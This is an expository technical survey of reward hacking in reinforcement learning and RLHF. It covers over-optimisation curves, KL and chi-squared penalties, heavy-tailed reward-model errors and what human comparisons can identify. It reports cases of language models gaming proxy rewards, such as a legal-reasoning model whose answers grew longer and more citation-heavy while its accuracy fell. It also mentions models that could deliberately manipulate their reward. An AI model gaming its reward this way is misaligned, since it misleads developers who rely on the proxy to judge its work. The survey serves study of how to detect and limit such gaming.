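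Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) acknowledge in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that there is no principled way to choose the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. Their method optimises for the worst true reward that has a given r, and they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. For a language model trained on a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter one standing in for the true reward, they selected r = 0.4 this way, which corresponds to an angle of 66°. If the projected angle were also 66°, the stopping rule would reject any step that increased the proxy reward at less than 92% of the fastest rate.

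Measured correlations are more useful as a warning sign. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes checking a proxy's correlation with expert scores before any reinforcement learning. Under simplifying assumptions, a positive correlation means that training on the proxy should raise the expert score, but developers can't use it to predict how long the rise will last.

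Visit counts are easier to get than the angle, though still hard. In small environments, they can be calculated exactly by solving a system of linear equations. Even there, Karwowski and colleagues could not follow steepest ascent exactly in their large experiment, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so they approximated it with two standard training methods. For larger environments, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy, and use its output to estimate the ratio of visit counts. Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too little training, so the policy still reached places that the reference policy never visited. They prove that the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, up to a term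 for how well the network can fit, so halving the part of the error that more data can remove takes sixteen times as many samples.

For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the visit count of any single answer is easy to compute. But the distance in the theorem is a sum of differences over all possible answers, and we can only sample those answers. If the model acts over many turns or uses tools, its visit counts also depend on how users and software respond.

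Another approach examines the network's weights instead of visit counts. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking in mathematical reasoning tasks. The change in direction resembles the turn at a face, but no theorem connects the two, and delaying reward hacking is a weaker result than the stopping rule's guarantee.

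### Over-optimisation measured in language models

Developers of language models therefore rely on measured curves. The standard ones come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements for a whole curve would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models against these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

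Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, measured from its initial level, closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had smaller values of β and so higher and later peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The team had found the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, so it was more than a curve drawn through known points.

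Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores no longer track the gold scores. If the proxy were simply the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for higher proxy scores would raise the gold score more slowly than the proxy score but would never lower the gold score. Their set-up could not measure the difference between the labels and what people want, and they advise against extrapolating to models capable of deliberately manipulating their reward.

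Later researchers found that the true reward also falls in other kinds of training. Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements helps, but the benefit shrinks with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In the experiments with expert feedback, reward models that output only a score were over-optimised within 200 training steps of each update.

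The true reward can start to fall early in training, well before a developer expecting the usual long rise would look for a peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run while its accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but the final result is clear. On 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal phrases.

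Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds a constant to the true reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that scoring mediocre answers too low can even make the true reward rise faster, because it steers the policy away from them. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case where the errors average zero and have a small variance at every level of the true goal, yet selecting for ever higher scores pushes the value of that goal to minus infinity. Large errors are rare in this case, but they are more common among the worst outcomes, so selecting for extreme scores favours those outcomes. A developer therefore cannot use the average size of a proxy's errors to decide when to stop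 optimising.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, provided a single setting controls that strength. So if a developer can measure the true reward and sees it rise and then start to fall, more optimisation will not make it rise again. Steepest ascent in an MDP has no such guarantee, because its path can turn at many faces.

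For language models, the nearest thing to a stopping rule computed in advance comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. In this model, whatever the method of learning from the comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

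σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise the bound. The logarithm grows so slowly that going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the achievable gain by only about 9%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. To use it as a stopping rule, a developer would set K proportional to log(pM) and fit the constant of proportionality to experiments, since nobody knows p for real prompts. The formula levels off as K grows and never turns down, so it estimates where further optimisation stops helping but doesn't limit how much true reward a developer might lose by going past that point.

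## What staying close to a reference policy guarantees

Unlike early stopping, which halts optimisation partway, the KL penalty used in RLHF changes which policy is optimal. Theorems about this penalty depend on how often the proxy reward has very large errors, rather than on the projected angle between the proxy and true rewards. Their guarantees are relative to the reference policy.

### The policy that the penalty selects

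For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that a policy gives answer y, π₀(y) the reference policy's probability for it, and R(y) its proxy reward. In this notation, the RLHF objective is

E_π[R(y)] − β · E_π[log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

The best policy has an explicit formula, which Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, use as their benchmark:

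π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π₀[exp(R(y)/β)].

To see why, write R(y) as β · log exp(R(y)/β) and move it into the logarithm of the penalty. The objective then equals

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

The best policy therefore multiplies each probability in the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often if β is 0.1. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Some developers cap the divergence at a fixed value instead of penalising it. The solution has the same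 form, with β chosen so that the divergence equals the cap.

### What the penalty is meant to buy

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the penalty is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward model by keeping the policy close to the kind of text that model was trained on. With a divergence of K nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), a policy can always give an answer that the reference policy gives with probability e⁻ᴷ. The reference policy would give that answer once in 148 attempts at 5 nats, and once in 485 million at 20 nats. The reward model's training data probably contained nothing like the 20-nat answer.

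The penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, because training still maximises the same faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. The paper notes that some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because large departures from the initial model can improve reasoning.

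Staying close to the reference policy protects against errors in the proxy only if a small divergence rules out a large increase in error. The proxy is the true reward V plus an error X. If X is normally distributed over the reference policy's answers, with standard deviation σ, then no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average error by more than σ√(2K). The bound by Aouad and colleagues has the same square root. Kwa and colleagues studied other distributions of X.

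### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᶜᵗ with c above 0. Incomes and financial returns are examples. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a quantity is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference distribution, other distributions can give it an arbitrarily large mean with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. If the quantity is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the mean, which approaches its value under the reference distribution as the divergence goes to zero. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the error and the true reward are related.

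Suppose that errors on the reference policy's answers exceed t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². Let a new policy put 1% of its probability on answers with such errors, and leave everything else in its old proportions. Its divergence from the reference policy is

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.22 nats,

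and its average error is at least 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. With normal errors, 0.22 nats could have raised the average by at most 0.66 standard deviations. More extreme errors are cheaper still. Putting 0.1% of the probability on errors above one billion costs about 0.03 nats and raises the average error to at least one million.

The general proof uses the same construction. It puts a probability of c/t on errors above t, which raises the average error by about c. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The result also applies to language models because a model generates its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

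The formula for the best policy also fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant Z, an average of exp(R/β), is then infinite for every β. The penalised objective has no maximum, however large the penalty, so there is always a policy that scores higher.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the damage is limited if the true reward is light-tailed, because a small divergence then keeps the true reward near its original level. In the example, the new policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time. The developer sees an enormous proxy reward, but the system is no more useful than before.

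### When errors are light-tailed

The positive theorem needs more assumptions. Kwa and colleagues state that the best policy's true reward grows without bound as β goes to zero if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The last step of their printed proof assumes this conclusion, but the formula for π* gives a direct argument. The factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy raises V exactly as it would if the proxy had no errors. This argument works for tails thinner than every exponential, such as normal ones. If a tail shrinks only as fast as an exponential, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no best policy exists.

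Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. There it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, which sounds harmless. But the highest proxy scores nearly all go to mediocre answers with large errors, so stronger optimisation never takes the average true reward far. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because mediocre answers near the top of their range need the smallest error to reach a given score.)

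The difference between light and heavy tails also matters in the same way if a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and raises the threshold indefinitely. When the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to its value before selection, because nearly all of them score highly due to error. When the error has a very thin tail, the average true reward grows without limit.

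To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the reference policy and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

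This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two reward models, but it isn't proof. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also measured the proxy reward rather than its error, though a light-tailed sum of two heavy-tailed parts would be unusual. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. The practical risk depends on whether its scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to scores high enough to cause harm.

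Gao and colleagues found that the true reward falls under strong optimisation, which a light-tailed error cannot cause if it is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and the true reward are dependent, for example if the features that inflate a score also make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

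Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, but the cutoff can misrepresent what people want. If a trading system's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, it gets the same reward for a loss ten times larger.

Another remedy is a divergence that penalizes extreme changes more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the Rényi divergences, which raise the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) to a power before averaging. Capping one of these limits how much the proxy reward can rise, even when the chance of a score above t shrinks as slowly as exp(−√t). The theorem does not extend to tails as heavy as 1/t², and it limits only how far the proxy reward can be inflated, which is weaker than guaranteeing a gain in true reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that open reward models often look light-tailed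 on ordinary prompts, so in one set of experiments they had to create the heavy tails artificially.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared bound

One member of that family, equivalent to the chi-squared divergence, does give a guarantee about the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues derived it from the correlation between the true and proxy rewards. Let μ₀ and μ be the visit counts of the reference policy and the new policy, each scaled to sum to 1. Let Z_true and Z_proxy be the true and proxy rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under μ₀. The proxy is r-correlated if the average of Z_true · Z_proxy under μ₀ is r, with r above 0. They define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

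Let G_true and G_proxy be the averages of Z_true and Z_proxy under μ. They are the gains of the new policy over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The derivation concerns the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for,

W = Z_proxy − r · Z_true.

Under μ₀, W has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r². Its average under μ is G_proxy − r · G_true. Since its average under μ₀ is zero, one can subtract μ₀ without changing anything, and then multiply and divide by √μ₀:

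G_proxy − r · G_true = Σ W · (μ − μ₀) = Σ [√μ₀ · W] · [(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the lengths of the two lists. The first list has length √(1 − r²). The square of the second list's length is Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, which is the chi-squared divergence χ². Rearranging gives

G_true ≥ [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

For example, let r be 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the new policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.5, its true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the divergence is 1 for the same proxy gain, the bound is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.125, which does not guarantee any improvement.

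Liu and colleagues sharpened this by computing the worst case exactly. Among all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy, the lowest possible gain is

r · G_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²).

In the first example, the sharper bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.25 to 0.40. In the second, it is about −0.12, so there is still no guarantee. The two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, when G_proxy is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ², so a developer can use the sharper bound to guarantee a larger gain, but not to certify a policy that the old bound couldn't.

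This condition has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine, and the proxy gain per unit of distance must exceed that sine. Unlike in their rule, distance here gives more weight to changes in things the reference policy rarely does.

For every r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy improves on the reference policy in both rewards without doing anything new. The developer can then keep the reference policy, for which the bound is zero. Maximising the bound therefore never leads to reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, though it may lead to no progress.

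### Why chi-squared instead of KL

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. The policy that put 1% of its probability on answers with errors above one million has a ratio of 10¹⁰ for those answers. They contribute 0.23 to its KL divergence and 10⁸ to its chi-squared divergence. The bound uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, 10,000, which is on the scale of the error.

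The theorem does not cover that example, because an error with a 1/t² tail has infinite variance, so its correlation with any other variable is undefined. With a 1/t³ tail, the variance is finite. The same construction puts 1% of the probability on errors above 10,000, again with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, and the average error rises by more than 100 standard deviations. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is still 10,000, so the bound does not certify this harmful policy unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

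The guarantee also depends on whether the penalty applies to actions or to visit counts. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two are equivalent. In longer runs, small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty on actions alone fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward. This is a problem for language models that work over many turns or use tools, since the standard penalty compares actions.

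The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in their experiments, with the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
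| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The choice between them mattered most for insulin dosing, where the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs that used KL. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because finding the best coefficient requires the true reward, which a developer would not have.

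### Learning under a penalty with an imperfect reward model

The bounds so far judge a finished policy. Hong and colleagues analyse the learning process, in which the system gives an answer, sees a noisy measurement of its true reward, refits its reward model and updates its policy by the exponential formula. The candidate reward models may all be wrong. Let ζ be the error of the best candidate at the prompt and answer where it is furthest off. KL-regret is the amount by which the penalised objective, computed with the true reward, falls short of its maximum, added up over T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of the order of

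(1/β) · [d · log(NT/δ) + T · ζ²],

where N is the number of candidates and d measures how complex they are as a class.

If d grows slowly, the first term's contribution per round shrinks over time. The second term adds about ζ²/β to the bound on the loss in every round, however long learning continues. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so with ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 this term is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. With β = 0.01 it is about 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound is useless. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the benchmark harder to match and the guarantee worse. For tasks with H steps, the error term also grows with the cube of H.

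These results exclude the heavy-tailed case by assumption. The measurement noise has to be light-tailed, and ζ has to bound the error on every possible answer, including those the reference policy almost never gives. Hong and colleagues name heavy-tailed errors as an open problem. The basic algorithm also must be given ζ in advance, although a standard wrapper can try several values. Their learner receives noisy measurements of the true reward, whereas RLHF has only human comparisons, which cover the possible answers to a limited extent.

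### The reference policy's own faults

All the guarantees of improvement are relative to the reference policy, and none of them shows that this policy is good. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best true reward, the new policy is within ε minus its guaranteed gain, but nobody knows ε for a language model. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice and the new policy repeats it, that does not count as reward hacking under their definition, because the true reward has not fallen.

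Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly note that, in practice, the KL penalty can produce a high-performing language model when the reference policy already performs well enough. They developed their method of repairing rewards for settings without such a policy. They prove low regret for a variant of that method, but only in small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features.

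Rare harms can also increase even when the average true reward improves. The inequality behind the chi-squared bound limits this increase. If the reference policy does something harmful in a share p of its steps, the new policy does so in a share of at most p + √(p(1 − p) · χ²). If p is one in a million and χ² is 0.25, as in the example with a guaranteed gain, the new policy could do the harmful thing in about 0.05% of its steps, 500 times as often as before. The average true reward could still rise, unless it penalises that harm heavily. Only acts that the reference policy never performs are certain to stay at zero, but a language model normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

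## What can be proved about rewards learned from human comparisons

To infer a reward from human comparisons, developers need a model of how a person's choice depends on the reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of the theory uses a model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If two answers a and b to the same prompt have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

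The logistic function σ gives a 50% chance of choosing either answer when their rewards are equal. The chance of choosing the better answer rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1 point and 95% when they differ by 3. If two people choose independently between answers 1 point apart, both pick the better one with probability 0.73² and both pick the worse one with probability 0.27², so they agree about 61% of the time. This is close to 63%, the lowest agreement rate in the projects that Casper and colleagues surveyed.

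Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If people preferred a to b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward for a is about 1 higher than for b. When people compare whole runs, the runs' returns take the place of the rewards.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is harmless for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, because the ranking of the answers and the best policy under a KL penalty also stay the same.

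Comparisons of longer runs leave more of the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much remains unknown in an MDP even with unlimited data. If people compare complete runs from the starting states and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, their comparisons determine the reward except for potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of transitions that can never occur. Neither affects which policy is best in that environment.

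This result depends on people making mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward between two runs is larger, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one run is than the other. Error-free comparisons show only the order. If people always prefer run A to B and B to C, we still can't tell whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, so the best policy may stay unknown when outcomes involve chance. Noisy comparisons avoid this problem only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

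The hidden constant can also matter. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end on success or failure. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger does best to go straight there. If every step were worth 2 points more, the robot would gain 1 point per step and do best never to arrive. People who compare segments of equal length would make the same choices under both rewards, because the extra points add equally to both segments. Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant. Skalse and colleagues show that when people compare possible segments of every length, only the rewards of impossible transitions stay undetermined.

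An outcome that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment, and the learned reward for it is then arbitrary. The problem gets worse if people judge an action by the return they expect to follow from it, a variant that Zhu and colleagues also study. These comparisons give information only about the average over an action's possible outcomes, not about each outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can then fit the training data perfectly and still give any expected reward to every action whose transition probabilities have changed, however slightly. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the next state.

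### Accurate predictions and a bad policy

Developers can test a learned reward by how often it ranks new pairs of answers correctly. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) bounds the rate of ranking errors for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO's learned reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

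Their training data cover k values, such as openness or aversion to risk. For each value there are q statements that express it and q that oppose it, and the model learns to say whether it would make each statement. After a set number of small training steps, the share of new statements that it gets wrong is at most

2kq² · e^(−q/45).

For ten values, this bound is above 1 until q reaches about 730 and falls to 0.05 at about 880. The q required for a given error grows only logarithmically with the number of values.

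The conditions are strict. The model's internal representations of the statements must form normally distributed clusters. The cluster centres may have a shared part of limited length, but apart from it they must lie in perpendicular directions. The spread within a cluster may be at most 1/(32√q), the representations may have at most 5q dimensions, q must be at least 40, and the answers may share only a few tokens. Training changes only the network's last layer. Im and Li checked the geometry on a set of statements about personality traits and found the directions nearly perpendicular after subtracting the shared part.

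The theorem also holds only with a certain probability, at least

1 − 8kq^(9/4) · exp(−min{c√q/5, q^(3/4)/256}),

where c is an unspecified constant. At q = 880 this expression is far below zero, so the theorem promises nothing there. With ten values it becomes positive only when q exceeds about 160,000, whatever c is. The logarithmic growth may still describe real training, but the theorem doesn't establish the sample sizes that Im and Li read off from it. Nor does it cover disagreement between people, since all the statements in a cluster have the same correct answer.

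Even if a developer had such a guarantee, the learned reward could still be dangerous to maximise. Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the data contain 9,999 comparisons of A with B but only one of B with C. The person making that one comparison picks C with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If they do, maximum likelihood pushes C's score as far above B's as the model permits, say 5 points. A's score comes out about 1 point above B's, as it should, so C gets the highest score despite being the worst answer.

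On new comparisons in the same proportions, this reward misranks only one pair in 10,000. But a policy that picks the top-scoring answer always gives C, with a regret of 2. This outcome has a 27% chance, so the expected regret is 0.54, and a million further comparisons of A with B would not lower it.

### Pessimism and coverage

The cautious method of Zhu and colleagues avoids this mistake by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each answer's estimated reward. In the example, let the margin be 8/√m for an answer that people have compared with B m times. A then scores 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and C scores 5 − 8 = −3, so the policy picks A.

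The general method collects all reward functions that are close enough to the fitted one to be plausible. It then finds each policy's pessimistic value, which is the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to it, and picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. That is at most two margins below the best policy's true value. The regret is therefore at most twice the best policy's margin, however uncertain the scores of bad answers are.

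Let φ(x, a) be the list of d features of answer a to prompt x, with the reward a weighted sum of them. Let Σ be the matrix that averages (φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′))(φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′))ᵀ over the n compared pairs, which records the directions in which the compared answers differed. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (s²n)) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖.

Here C is a universal constant, φ* is the average feature list of the best policy's answers, and v is any baseline the developer chooses, such as the most common feature list in the data. The last factor measures coverage, and it is large if the best answers differ from the baseline in a direction that few comparisons cover. With B as the baseline in the three-answer example, the factor is about 1. If A and B had been the pair with only one comparison, it would be 100, and the bound would be 100 times as large.

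The number s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward difference. It is about 0.2 when that difference is 1 and 0.007 when it is 5, a drop that raises the number of comparisons needed almost 900-fold. More comparisons are needed because people nearly always choose the better answer whether it is 5 or 6 points better, which makes the two differences hard to tell apart. When people compare whole runs, differences in return can grow with the length of the run, so s can shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

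The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The true reward is exactly a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and the features and weights have known size limits. The weights sum to zero, which removes the constant that comparisons cannot reveal.
- People choose by the Bradley–Terry model, independently from one comparison to the next, and according to the true reward.
- The prompts in the data come from the same distribution as the prompts on which the policy will be judged.
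- The developer finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit and the exact policy with the highest pessimistic value.
- The comparisons vary in every direction that the weights can take. Otherwise the theorem adds a small constant to Σ and a corresponding error to the bound.

For whole runs, Zhu and colleagues also assume known transition probabilities.

No method can do much better under these assumptions. For any method and any sufficiently large n, there is a problem with the stated coverage on which the regret is at least on the order of √(d/n) times the coverage factor. The upper bound also holds if any other policy replaces the best one, both in the coverage factor and as the standard of comparison. A developer whose data cover only mediocre answers can therefore still guarantee a result about as good as the best of those answers.

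Zhu and colleagues concede that the method may not be directly usable for neural networks, because the features change during training and nobody has an exact set of plausible reward functions. They suggest the KL penalty as a rough substitute.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Another way to improve coverage is to ask people to compare the current policy's answers. In each round, greedy online RLHF samples answers from the current policy, asks people to choose between them, refits the reward to all the choices so far, and updates the policy with the exponential formula for KL-penalised training. "Greedy" means that the method uses the fitted reward directly, without subtracting a margin.

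Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved that this procedure's expected total regret over T rounds stays below a constant that does not depend on T. Regret here means the true reward lost by giving the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest. If the comparisons are collected in advance from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Earlier work had shown that regret under the penalised objective, which scores the whole random policy, grows at most logarithmically in T.

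The conclusion is much stronger than the √(d/n) limit seems to allow because of one assumption. For almost every prompt, the best answer must beat every other answer the reference policy can give by at least a fixed margin. This must hold for every reward function the learner might fit, not just the true one. The lower bound allows a different problem for each n, including problems where the reward gap between the best two answers shrinks as n grows.

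Kang also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the learner can fit, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two answers, and that every fit is exact. The class must be compact, which roughly means that, for any given accuracy, a finite set of functions can approximate every function in the class. The prompt distribution, the reference policy and the penalty stay fixed.

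Under these assumptions, a fitted reward has either zero regret or at least some fixed positive amount. Every reward with positive regret also predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some fixed margin. Since rewards are bounded, the exponential formula can lower an answer's probability only by a limited factor, so the data keep covering every answer the reference policy can give. The chance of fitting a wrong reward then falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the total expected loss is finite.

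That sum can be very large. Suppose people compare two answers per round, rewards lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and every reward with positive regret has an average prediction loss at least 0.1 above that of the true reward. The constant in the theorem is then over 400 million times the largest loss possible in one round, and it grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

The margin condition is hard to believe for text, because replacing one word in the best answer with a synonym barely changes its reward, and a language model gives both versions some probability. Kang argues that people cannot notice such small differences, so the margin should separate answers that are noticeably different. But the theorem requires a single best answer, and a near-copy of that answer violates the condition as written.

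Kang's simulation converged far sooner than the constant suggests. With six possible answers, regret fell to essentially zero before round 100 in 50 runs. Kang searched for a test problem with a large margin and used the 47th candidate. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not satisfy its conditions, because the fitted class included a reward that ties all the answers, which breaks the margin assumption.

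### When people judge a step by where it leads

More comparisons help only if people choose according to the reward the learner is trying to find. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines people who also consider what a step makes possible later. Somebody who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. A system that concludes this person enjoys vegetables has mistaken a means for an end.

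Their example has three states: the common state, the means and the end, with rewards of 0, −1 and M respectively. From the common state, the action "move" leads to the means with probability ε and otherwise leaves the system where it is. From the means, "move" leads to the end, and from there the system always returns to the common state. The action "stay" can keep the system in the common state or at the means for any number of steps. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

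If ε is 0.1 and M is 10, a policy that always moves spends an average of ten steps in the common state for every one step at the means and one at the end. Its average reward is (10 × 0 − 1 + 10)/12 = 0.75, the best attainable.

The relative value of a state is the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed this average under the best policy. If we set this value to 0 for the common state, the end has a value of 10 − 0.75 = 9.25, because the system collects 10 points there and returns to the common state. The means has a value of −1 − 0.75 + 9.25 = 7.5.

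Suppose people compare two steps from the same state and judge each by its reward plus the value of the state it reaches, but the learner uses the standard formula, which contains only rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states.

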